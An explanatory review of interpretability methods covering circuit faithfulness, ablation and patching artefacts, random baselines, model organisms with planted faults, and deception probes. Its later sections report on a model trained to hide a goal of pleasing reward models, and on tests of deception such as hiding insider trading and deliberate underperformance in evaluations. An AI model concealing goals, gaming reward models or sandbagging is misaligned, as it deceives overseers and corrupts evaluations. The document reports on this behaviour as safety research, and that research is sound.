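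Rai and colleagues' way of counting transfers affects how reliable their totals are. They counted only a shortfall as a failure, so a circuit that scored far too high passed. The eighth-box circuit, for example, scored 1.22 on first-box prompts, where the first-box circuit scored 0.80, and they counted this as a successful transfer. Nainani and colleagues' score of 2.59 would also have passed, although it was an artefact. Some of the failures, however, were trivial. On the addition task, no shortfall was larger than about three percentage points, and two pairs failed only because chance variation there was even smaller.

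Rai and colleagues also tested a variant with an extra sentence about Mary, much like Nainani and colleagues' first alteration. In GPT-2, the original circuit was at least as faithful on this variant as the variant's own circuit (0.61 against 0.56), but the variant's circuit was less faithful than the original circuit on the original prompts (0.55 against 0.73). Nainani and colleagues' results suggest it should have done well there, because their circuit for the altered prompts contained the whole original circuit. The studies searched for circuits in different ways, though, and faithfulness scores depend on the ablation used. GPT-2 also got only 68 per cent of the longer prompts right, and Rai and colleagues caution that a drop may reflect a harder variant rather than a different mechanism.

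### Why a faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms

All these comparisons start from a circuit that is faithful on its own prompts, but such a circuit may not be a single mechanism. To test this, Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1 using an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts, then compared it with the circuits found on each task alone.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
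|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits found on addition alone and entity binding alone were each nearly useless on the other task, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. But the circuit found on a mixture of the tasks did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its connections, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither, so the search had mostly combined the two circuits.

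A circuit that contains two mechanisms can score as high as a circuit that contains one, because of how researchers find and score circuits. The search ranks connections by their average effect over all the prompts. A connection with an effect of 0.8 on half the prompts and none on the rest averages 0.4, so it ranks above one with an effect of 0.3 on every prompt. The strongest connections for each task therefore end up in the same circuit. When researchers score this circuit on an addition prompt, the parts that do addition are present, and the parts that keep track of boxes evidently do little harm. The score doesn't penalize parts that are idle on a given prompt.

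Mixing doesn't always have this effect. When Rai and colleagues repeated the experiment with a cruder way of estimating the effects, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. A faithful circuit can also be incomplete, as it was for the children's-story prompts, where the model had other ways to produce the same word.

Failure cases are especially prone to this problem because researchers group them by how the output looks. A set of "hallucinations" may include misremembered dates and invented book titles, which could have different causes, and one circuit could still be faithful to all of them. Similarly, a circuit found on failures and normal runs together could be faithful to both without any shared mechanism. Researchers would learn more by finding the circuit on failures alone and testing it on normal runs alone, then doing the reverse.

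Rai and colleagues propose first grouping the prompts by which connections matter on them, and then searching for circuits. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, this largely separated the two variants, with at least 87 per cent of prompts in groups made up mostly of their own variant. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random groups. Grouping could therefore reveal that a set of failures has two very different causes, but it would probably miss subtler differences.

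### Simplified versions of a model on new inputs

Many interpretability findings come from a simplified version of a model that is easier to interpret. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such versions still match the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small two-layer models to predict the correct closing bracket in strings with 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the numbers that determine where the second layer attends, keeping only the few directions along which they varied most across a sample of training strings.

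On familiar patterns of brackets, a simplified version of the model with just four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so a researcher relying on that version would have underestimated the original. Another simplification, which forced the model to attend to a single bracket at a time, would have led the researcher to overestimate the original, because the simplified model did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

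Friedman and colleagues also compared the errors. Within the familiar range of depths, a simplified version with eight directions made the same sort of mistake as the original model, attending to brackets two levels too deep or too shallow. Beyond depth ten, the errors no longer matched. The simplified version therefore explained some of the model's failures well and others poorly, even on the same task. The researchers think the strongest directions capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which are usually enough for familiar strings. New strings may depend on weaker directions that the simplification removed.

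The results were less uniform in slightly larger models trained on Java code. Simplified versions of these models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but just as well on Java with deeper nesting. The gap between Java and the other languages was widest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on those words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Friedman and colleagues compare this with early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Later studies using natural scenes found cells that grids could not have revealed, because they respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

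Sparse autoencoders are also simplified stand-ins, since researchers read their features in place of the model's own activations. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out a formal test of when to trust one. Take a sentence, and let H be a set of activations that covers what the model computes at one layer when words in the sentence are swapped for synonyms. If R(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation h, the autoencoder matches the model to within δ when

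‖h − R(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H

The left-hand side is the largest error in any single entry of the activation. Ladner and Althoff call the autoencoder faithful when δ is "sufficiently small", but they don't give a number. The bound has to hold for every activation in H, whereas the faithfulness score for circuits is an average over prompts.

Finding the smallest valid δ exactly is usually infeasible, so the researchers found lower and upper limits for it. They got the lower limit by searching for activations with large errors, and the upper limit by using software that proves properties of neural networks. Both limits rose in the later layers of GPT-2, so the growing error there was real and not just a weakness of the proof. Ladner and Althoff consider the error arguably too large for meaningful interpretation. Retraining one autoencoder with this test in mind reduced the proved upper limit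 by about 90 per cent.

They also measured how much small changes in wording alter the features that a researcher would read. With one GPT-2 autoencoder, swapping a single word for a synonym left roughly 11 of the 20 strongest features in place, averaged over layers, and a full paraphrase left fewer than five. In the most stable case they tested, the figures were about 18 and 14. In their example, the strongest features for a request about growing a pathogen were about pathogens, but after a synonym swap they were about workplace culture. Some of the instability comes from the model itself, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word after 21 per cent of the single-word swaps. This may be why the retrained autoencoder, though far more accurate, provably kept only two or three of its top 20 features.

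By this standard, a researcher can trust a stand-in on inputs where someone has proved that its error is small, if it also has enough features to represent what matters. For now, the proofs cover one layer at a time, and only inputs close to particular sentences. Proving a small error around a failing prompt would support the explanation of the failure on that prompt and its paraphrases, but ordinary prompts would need their own proofs.

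### Predicting new behaviour from familiar inputs

There is also evidence that observations of a model on familiar inputs can predict its behaviour on quite different ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting. They then tested the models on strings like "())(", which pass the first rule and fail the second. Most models followed one rule or the other, although nearly all had been indistinguishable in accuracy on familiar strings.

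Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, at the end of a string, picked out positions according to whether more brackets had closed than opened by each one. Models with such heads on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. The result was similar for 79 models that turned English statements into questions. In a sentence such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model could move either "does" or "do" to the front. Models with heads that attended to the main verb's auxiliary ("does" here) on familiar sentences were more likely to choose correctly in sentences where moving the first auxiliary gives the wrong answer.

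Ablation did not confirm the obvious explanation that these heads carry out the rule they predict. When the researchers forced every head in the bracket models to spread its attention evenly, some models became worse at applying the nesting rule to new strings, as expected if the heads carried it out. Others became better, so the attention patterns that predicted the rule had been hindering its use. In the question-forming models, ablating the relevant heads made essentially no difference.

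These results are good evidence that a finding can be useful for prediction without correctly describing the mechanism. They are less useful for investigating a single large model. Li and colleagues could establish the correlation because they already knew how hundreds of models behaved on new inputs, but a company trying to understand its latest model has no such population to compare it with.

The causal results also transferred much less well than the predictions. Spreading attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but its effects on new strings were often large. Across models, the correlation between the effects on familiar and new strings was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable on new ones. If so, ablating a mechanism during a failure could make it look indispensable when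 the model can easily do without it in normal use.

On the new strings, a few of the one-layer models followed neither rule and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have been doing this on familiar strings, because it would have given the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. The researchers think the shortcut was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Someone who studied only the new strings would have found a real mechanism that had no detectable effect on the models' ordinary behaviour.

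### From failures to successes

Rai and colleagues compared versions of tasks that their models mostly did well, and the other experiments went from familiar inputs to new or harder ones. None of them tested whether a mechanism found in a model's failures also operates when the model succeeds. The results make it risky to assume that a mechanism found in failures also produces correct answers, but they don't show how often one does.

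Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, compared GPT-2 small's failed and successful runs on one task. The model failed 61 of 300 Mary-and-John prompts, and they used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that distinguished the two groups. The feature that did so best was about 56 times as active in the failures, and its published label was "cryptographic keys". John was handing over "the keys" in 45 of the prompts, and the model failed 42 of those, compared with 19 of the other 255. The feature was also active in the three successful "keys" prompts, so it was responding to the word, not the failure.

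Removing the feature from the 45 prompts did not improve accuracy, which fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. When the researchers generated new sets of prompts, the model still failed most of those with "the keys", but this feature was the best at distinguishing failures in only one of five sets. The ablation doesn't rule out that the word's representation contributed to the failures, because nine other features distinguished them almost as well and may have carried the same information.

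The name-choosing heads may have worked as usual in many of the failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any answer other than the right name as a failure, so the model may often have failed by continuing with some other word, as in "gave the keys to the". Wang and colleagues compared only the two names and found that the same model preferred the right one more than 99 per cent of the time. Testing this explanation would require running the same circuit on the failures and the successes and comparing what those heads do in each.

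## Failures caused by intervening in the model, and the artefacts they produce

A researcher who causes a failure by altering part of a model can always compare it with a success, because the unaltered model is run on the same prompt. The two runs differ only in the alteration and its consequences. Naturally occurring failures never have such a closely matched control. But the alteration can have effects the researcher didn't intend, and some of the damage may be an artefact of the method, from which we learn nothing about how the model normally works.

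### From damage to function

When a researcher ablates one attention head in the Mary-and-John task, the drop in the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" measures how much the head matters, and the kind of error suggests what the head does. If the model tends to answer "John", for example, the head may have helped suppress names that occur twice.

Patching is a more specific test, in which the replacement activation comes from a prompt with a different correct answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves a component's activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt and inserts it while the model processes the Colosseum prompt. If the answer changes to "Paris", the component seems to carry the landmark's location.

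As with studies of brain injuries, both methods work only if the intervention removes or changes a single piece of information and leaves the rest of the model as it normally is.

### What to put in the component's place

To remove an attention head's contribution, a researcher has to replace its activation with another value. Suppose a head outputs 5 when the repeated name came first in the sentence and 7 when it came second. Replacing the output with zero or with the average, 6, gives later layers a value that never occurred in training. A value from a randomly chosen prompt will be a normal 5 or 7, but about half the time it will indicate the wrong order, while other heads may still indicate the right one. All three replacements remove the information, as intended, but they may also cause errors in the rest of the model.

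Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. To separate them, they look for the constant that does the least damage. In simplified notation, the damage from setting a component to the value a is

Δ(a) = average over prompts x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component set to a, and L measures how far apart the two are. Optimal ablation uses the value of a that makes Δ smallest. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so this deletes as much as zero, the average or a random draw would. Any extra damage from those methods must therefore be spoofing.

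Li and Janson compared the methods on the Mary-and-John task, using GPT-2 small's attention heads and its MLP layers (the parts of the model that process each token separately). For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as values from random prompts and 33 per cent as much as averages. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value rather than the loss of the component. Values from random prompts did more damage than averages even though they were real activations, probably because a specific wrong signal disrupts later layers more than a vague one.

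The result was much closer, at 89 per cent, when the replacement came from the same sentence with different names. Such a prompt leaves nearly everything else unchanged, but is hard to construct for less formulaic behaviour. The choice of method also affects which components look important. Component rankings under this replacement had a correlation of only 0.59 with those under zero ablation, but 0.91 with those under optimal ablation.

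Optimal ablation does not remove spoofing completely, because any value it substitutes may still convey information to later layers. The best constant may also be one that the model never produces. The method measures how well the model could perform without the component's information, which may differ from how much the model normally relies on it.

### When other components compensate

One reason for the difference is that later layers can partly compensate for an ablated one. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to the score of the right answer, a later attention layer adds 1 and an MLP layer subtracts 2, for a total of 3. When a researcher ablates the first attention layer, the later one adds 3 and the MLP layer subtracts only 1, for a total of 2. The ablation lowers the score by 1, although the ablated layer had contributed 4.

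In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and measured each layer's importance in two ways: the layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's answer in an untouched run, and the fall in that score when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to fall by more, because ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

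To see why, they measured every layer's direct contribution again after each ablation. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed much more than before, and the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. On average, these changes only partly made up for the ablation. They also occurred in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and could have taught the model to cope with missing parts. Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit that behave somewhat like the heads that normally copy the name.

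When a backup component compensates for an ablated one, a researcher can misjudge both. The ablated component seems less important than it normally is, and the backup seems more important, because the researcher sees it doing work that the ablated component mostly does in normal operation. Similarly, the patient RV's unusual way of comparing shapes may exist in healthy people without determining their answers.

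Redundancy causes similar problems even when nothing in the model adapts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Setting A to zero does not change the output, because B still carries the input, and vice versa. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. A search for a small circuit might find either A or B, since each alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly.

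A different intervention gives the right answer here. If the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which shows that A can affect the output. The same test works for B. But in a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal the separate routes. An ablation may do no damage because the component was inactive, because other active components had the same function, or because another component compensated for its loss.

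### How patching can activate a dormant pathway

Compensation usually makes a component look less important than it is, but patching can also make a component look important when it normally does nothing for the task. This happens when researchers patch one direction in an activation, hoping to change only one feature.

In a simple example, an activation has two entries. The first is 2 when Mary's name comes first and −2 when John's does, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 on every prompt, though later layers would respond if it changed. Neither entry affects the answer in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call the first entry's direction disconnected and the second's dormant.

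Now the researcher patches along the diagonal between them, v = (1, 1)/√2. The rule for patching from prompt A into prompt B is

patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b)v

where a and b are the activations on the two prompts. With a = (2, 0) and b = (−2, 0), v·a is √2 and v·b is −√2. The difference is 2√2, and multiplying it by v gives (2, 2). The patched activation is therefore (−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2). The second entry is now 2, a value it never has on any real prompt, and later layers respond to it. The answer may change exactly as it would if the researcher had found the model's representation of name order.

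Patching the whole activation exposes the problem, because it replaces (−2, 0) with (2, 0), and later layers ignore the difference. Removing the disconnected part of v also exposes it, because that leaves only the second entry, where the two prompts don't differ.

Makelov and colleagues ran both checks on GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the greatest effect on the answer. They applied it to an MLP layer that seemed to play almost no part in the Mary-and-John circuit, and to the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed on average. A value above 100 per cent means that the patch reversed the average preference.

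| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. An MLP layer can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 internal values but outputs only 768, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions are disconnected.

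The same effect may explain why earlier researchers could change a fact in a model by editing layers that did not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that a standard method of editing facts is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, which can work by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model normally stores the fact.

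### The reply from the method's developers

Several developers of distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the patches reveal real facts about how networks distribute information. They also argued that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it can reject genuine representations.

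Wu and colleagues' main example is a small network from the original paper by Makelov and colleagues. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third value as the real route. When Wu and colleagues patched that value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, the output became 5, as it should. They then removed the disconnected part of the third value's direction, which changed it from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the new direction gave an output of only 1.8, so by this test even the real route looks like an illusion.

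The output of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length, but Makelov and colleagues define patching with a direction of length one. Rescaling to that length changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), so the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5 and the real route passes. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote but expect it to strengthen their objection. The illusory direction in this network, which combines the first two hidden values, leaves the same remainder and so passes too. The network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

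Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a patch can remove half of a tiny preference without changing any answers, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that 46.7 per cent was a large effect for a single component, since several components usually contribute to an answer and three such patches together would change it. Wu and colleagues also reasonably object that the directions in the factual recall experiment would probably fail on other facts, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

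The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment, patching changed the answer in about 4 per cent of cases for the MLP layer and 70 per cent for the residual stream. They mostly dispute how to describe a pathway that exists but normally has no effect. For ordinary behaviour, the most useful result is the −8 per cent from patching the whole layer, which doesn't depend on the disputed test. When the whole layer takes the value it has on the other prompt, the answer does not move towards the other name. The patch along one direction is evidence that the pathway exists, but not that it is active.

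### How the procedure affects the score

Measuring a circuit's faithfulness means altering far more of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* pointed out in 2024 that the type of ablation changes the task the circuit has to perform, so the score varies with the type used. The scores might still be good enough for choosing the better of two circuits.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this with pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts, then checked whether the better one had the higher faithfulness score. The circuits came from four automated search methods. Some circuits were for tasks in language models trained in the usual way, and others were for small models with known mechanisms built in. The table shows how often the worse circuit had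 the higher faithfulness score.

| Models | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the usual way | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Built with known mechanisms | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

The comparison favours the first column, because Geng and colleagues also used values from other prompts to measure how well the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour. The mistakes in that column were also usually small. In the models trained in the usual way, the wrongly chosen circuit scored one or two percentage points lower on average than the better one. Zero ablation could lead to much larger mistakes. In a task about comparing years, with circuits the researchers had made by altering a published one, it favoured the worse circuit in 53 per cent of pairs, and in those pairs the worse circuit scored about 26 points lower on average.

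Geng and colleagues suspected that the components inside a circuit behave differently when their surroundings change. They took 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 where the original replacements came from other prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair and needed only one to work, which made success easier, but that one also had to work on new prompts. The restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuit could not compute itself. Even so, this is good evidence that real activations can distort a circuit's behaviour when they come from the wrong prompt.

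How researchers compare circuits can matter as much as how they score them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, asked whether two models share a circuit, a question that also arises when comparing a misbehaving retrained model with the original. They trained models to predict the next step in short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary version with one in which three quarters of the weights were zero. They listed the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each version. The overlap between the lists (the number of heads on both, divided by the number on either) averaged 0.666, roughly what two lists sharing eight heads would give.

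But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking the heads in a fixed order that was the same for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. In a second comparison, of groups of connections, two circuits extracted from the same model had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size.

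One of their findings about function is more convincing. In the sparse model, they ablated the components that belonged to the circuit for proofs combining several rules but not to the circuits for the individual rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5 per cent or higher. The drop is therefore unlikely to be the result of general damage to the model.

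### Comparing findings with a random network

Sheng and Fu used random selections as a baseline for overlap, and a random network can serve as a baseline for other findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper collects similar results from interpretability, where probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction that changed GPT-2's answers, and its effect was even stronger.

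The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on networks that lack the supposed mechanism. If B is the number of random networks and k is the number that score at least as well as the real one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual significance threshold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes that use the activations of BERT, an older language model, to detect whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model.

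A probing result can pass this test. A probe can estimate the location of a named place fairly well from the numbers that represent the name's tokens before the first layer, and it can still do so after those numbers pass through random layers. But in the final layers of a small trained model, the estimates were clearly better than in the randomised versions, so training had added something. Beating random guesses would not have shown this, because the information may already be in the input.

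Depending on the question, researchers can instead randomise a single layer, use a partly trained model or shuffle the labels. In a study of failures, shuffling the labels "failure" and "success" and searching again for features that distinguish the two groups would help filter out features that stand out by luck. It would not have caught the "cryptographic keys" feature, because prompts containing that word really did fail more often. Random baselines can rule out some false findings without showing what a feature represents or whether the model uses it in ordinary behaviour.

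### What values from the normal range can fix

Interventions are still the most direct evidence of causation. A researcher who changes an activation and sees a different answer knows that the change caused the difference. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which neurons that closely tracked a concept had little or no effect on tasks that used it, which passive recording could not have revealed. The artefacts affect what else the researcher can conclude, particularly about runs without an intervention.

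Taking replacement values from real prompts avoids individual activations that the model never produces, and is clearly better than using zeros, but the values may still not fit together. An activation that is normal on one prompt can be inconsistent with everything else the model has computed on another, as the 49 reversals suggest. Using a donor prompt that differs only in the property under study reduces this problem, and patching a whole component avoids the mixture of old and new values that activated the dormant pathway.

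Later layers can compensate for an ablation even when the replacement values are realistic, as they did when McGrath and colleagues took all their replacements from real prompts. It helps to measure each component's direct contribution in an unmodified run, and to ablate the suspected backup at the same time as the component. Redundant routes and arbitrary scoring choices remain problems, so researchers should repeat the analysis with more than one kind of ablation and report any circuits that perform equally well.

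The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream shows what these checks can establish together. In untouched runs, it clearly separated sentences with Mary first from those with John first. The heads that normally suppress the repeated name write to it. Its similarity to the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Patching it changed the answer in about three quarters of cases, so the direction can control the answer, and the untouched runs show that the model already uses it to tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

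## Tools developed on planted failures and tried on ordinary behaviour

Researchers know which fault they planted in a model organism, so they can check an explanation against the right answer, which they can't do with a naturally occurring failure. To test an interpretability tool, they give it to an investigator who hasn't been told about the fault and see whether the investigator finds it. Several tools have done well in such tests. It is less clear that they help with behaviour nobody planted, and results so far are mostly discouraging.

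### Auditing a model with a known fault

Researchers call these tests auditing games, and several have used the chocolate-loving version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its hidden goal is to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and it refuses to confess to this, as Cooney, Africa and Irving note in *Did you lie?* (2026). In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that AI agents with an NLA were better at finding the root cause of this model's misconduct than agents using other methods. The agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing the data that had given the model its goal, which earlier work had relied on.

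This is good evidence that NLA descriptions can reveal something a model conceals. NLAs may be good at revealing hidden goals in general, but this was one altered model, and its training may have made the goal unusually easy to see.

### The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

Most planted faults come from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The fine-tuning is narrow if all the data concerns one topic or habit. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms made in this way from seven models. They ran each organism and its original on the same 10,000 web texts, which had nothing to do with the planted fault, and calculated the average difference between their activations:

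δ_j = average over texts of (h_j(fine-tuned) − h_j(original))

Here h_j is the activation for the j-th token at the middle layer, and the researchers used only the first five tokens of each text. When they translated these differences into words, the results often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". The differences should have revealed little about the fine-tuning if it had affected only the relevant topics.

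The researchers could also steer the models with the differences. One organism had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers added its activation difference back in and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent that was given both such words and steered answers was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

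Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can reduce its errors by representing cake all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. Removing the difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data but better on other text, which supports this explanation. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, although in some cases the model then learned the planted fault less well.

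There is no reason to expect such a trace from a fault that develops during a model's general training, because the training data covers thousands of topics. An investigator who finds a planted fault may therefore be detecting the fine-tuning, and the same method could find nothing in a model whose fault arose naturally.

### How much depends on the training method

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern by planting the same faults in different ways in versions of OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters each. The three faults were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

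Six of the seven training methods fine-tuned a finished model on example conversations, documents containing the fault, or pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers tried each kind of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated material. The seventh method, meant to be more realistic, changed part of the data in a late stage of OLMo's original training, so that the model acquired the fault along with its normal habits.

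A model that shows its fault more often is easier to investigate, so the researchers adjusted the training until the models with each fault showed it about equally often when the relevant topic came up. Most had rates within six percentage points of the rate for the version with altered original data. The researchers also checked that the fault rarely appeared elsewhere, and excluded the submarine models trained on documents because an investigator could partly guess the fault from their ordinary answers.

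Szablewski and colleagues then tried four tools on the 61 models. One was activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The others were steering with activation differences, as in Minder and colleagues' experiments, and two "lenses" that translate activations into words. The version presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, covered 54 models and included sparse autoencoders among the four tools. The expanded version leaves sparse autoencoders out of the main results because they had given little valid signal.

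The researchers also made 96 "students", each of which learned a fault from another model's answers. The table shows how often an investigator using activation oracles identified the fault.

| How the model acquired its fault | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, altered original data only | 10.8% |
| Learned from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
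| Learned from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Learned from a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

These models all behaved similarly, but the success rate varied greatly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the students were harder to investigate because they had learned from another model's natural answers. Fine-tuning data is often stylistically odd, and the tools may partly be detecting that oddness.

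No simple rule predicted which models would be easy. The ranking of the training methods changed with the fault, the tool and the underlying model. Mixing in unrelated material, which Minder and colleagues had found very effective, made the fault harder to find with activation oracles in two of eight comparisons on OLMo, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Retraining the cake models on the same data in a different order changed little, so the differences between methods are unlikely to be random variation. But there is no standard correction to apply to a success rate from one organism, just as there is none for a medical test tried only on clear cases.

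The tools also did best when the investigator could compare the faulty model with its original, but a company investigating its latest model often has no fault-free version of it. However, the models tested were very small and their faults were trivial, and a complex fault in a large model might be easier to read from its activations. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many ways, including student models.

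A model must also do more than show the planted fault to be a realistic subject. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a model organism should keep the general abilities of the original model, and that its writing and activations should look natural on unrelated prompts. According to the paper's comparison of earlier work, the Haiku 3.5 auditing model and the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* were checked only for how often they showed the planted behaviour.

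### Probes trained on instructed deception

Researchers can also induce a fault with a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) did this to train a probe for deception, using a design described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). They instructed the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, then supplied the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the", as the model's reply. The reply is the same under both instructions and stops before the statement becomes true or false, so any difference between the activations must come from the instruction.

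The probe scores each activation by the same multiply-and-add method as the cat probe, with weights chosen to separate the two conditions. To score a whole reply, the researchers average these scores over its tokens:

s = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n

where w is the list of weights and h₁ to hₙ are the activations for the reply's n tokens. They flag the reply if s exceeds a threshold. They set this threshold on ordinary chat, using replies to harmless instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca, so that only 1 per cent of those replies would exceed it.

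In the original tests, which included concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly in an evaluation, the probe had an AUROC above 0.96. (The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance.) The probe reportedly detected at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. These results suggested that a mechanism found in very artificial cases of deception also operated in more realistic ones.

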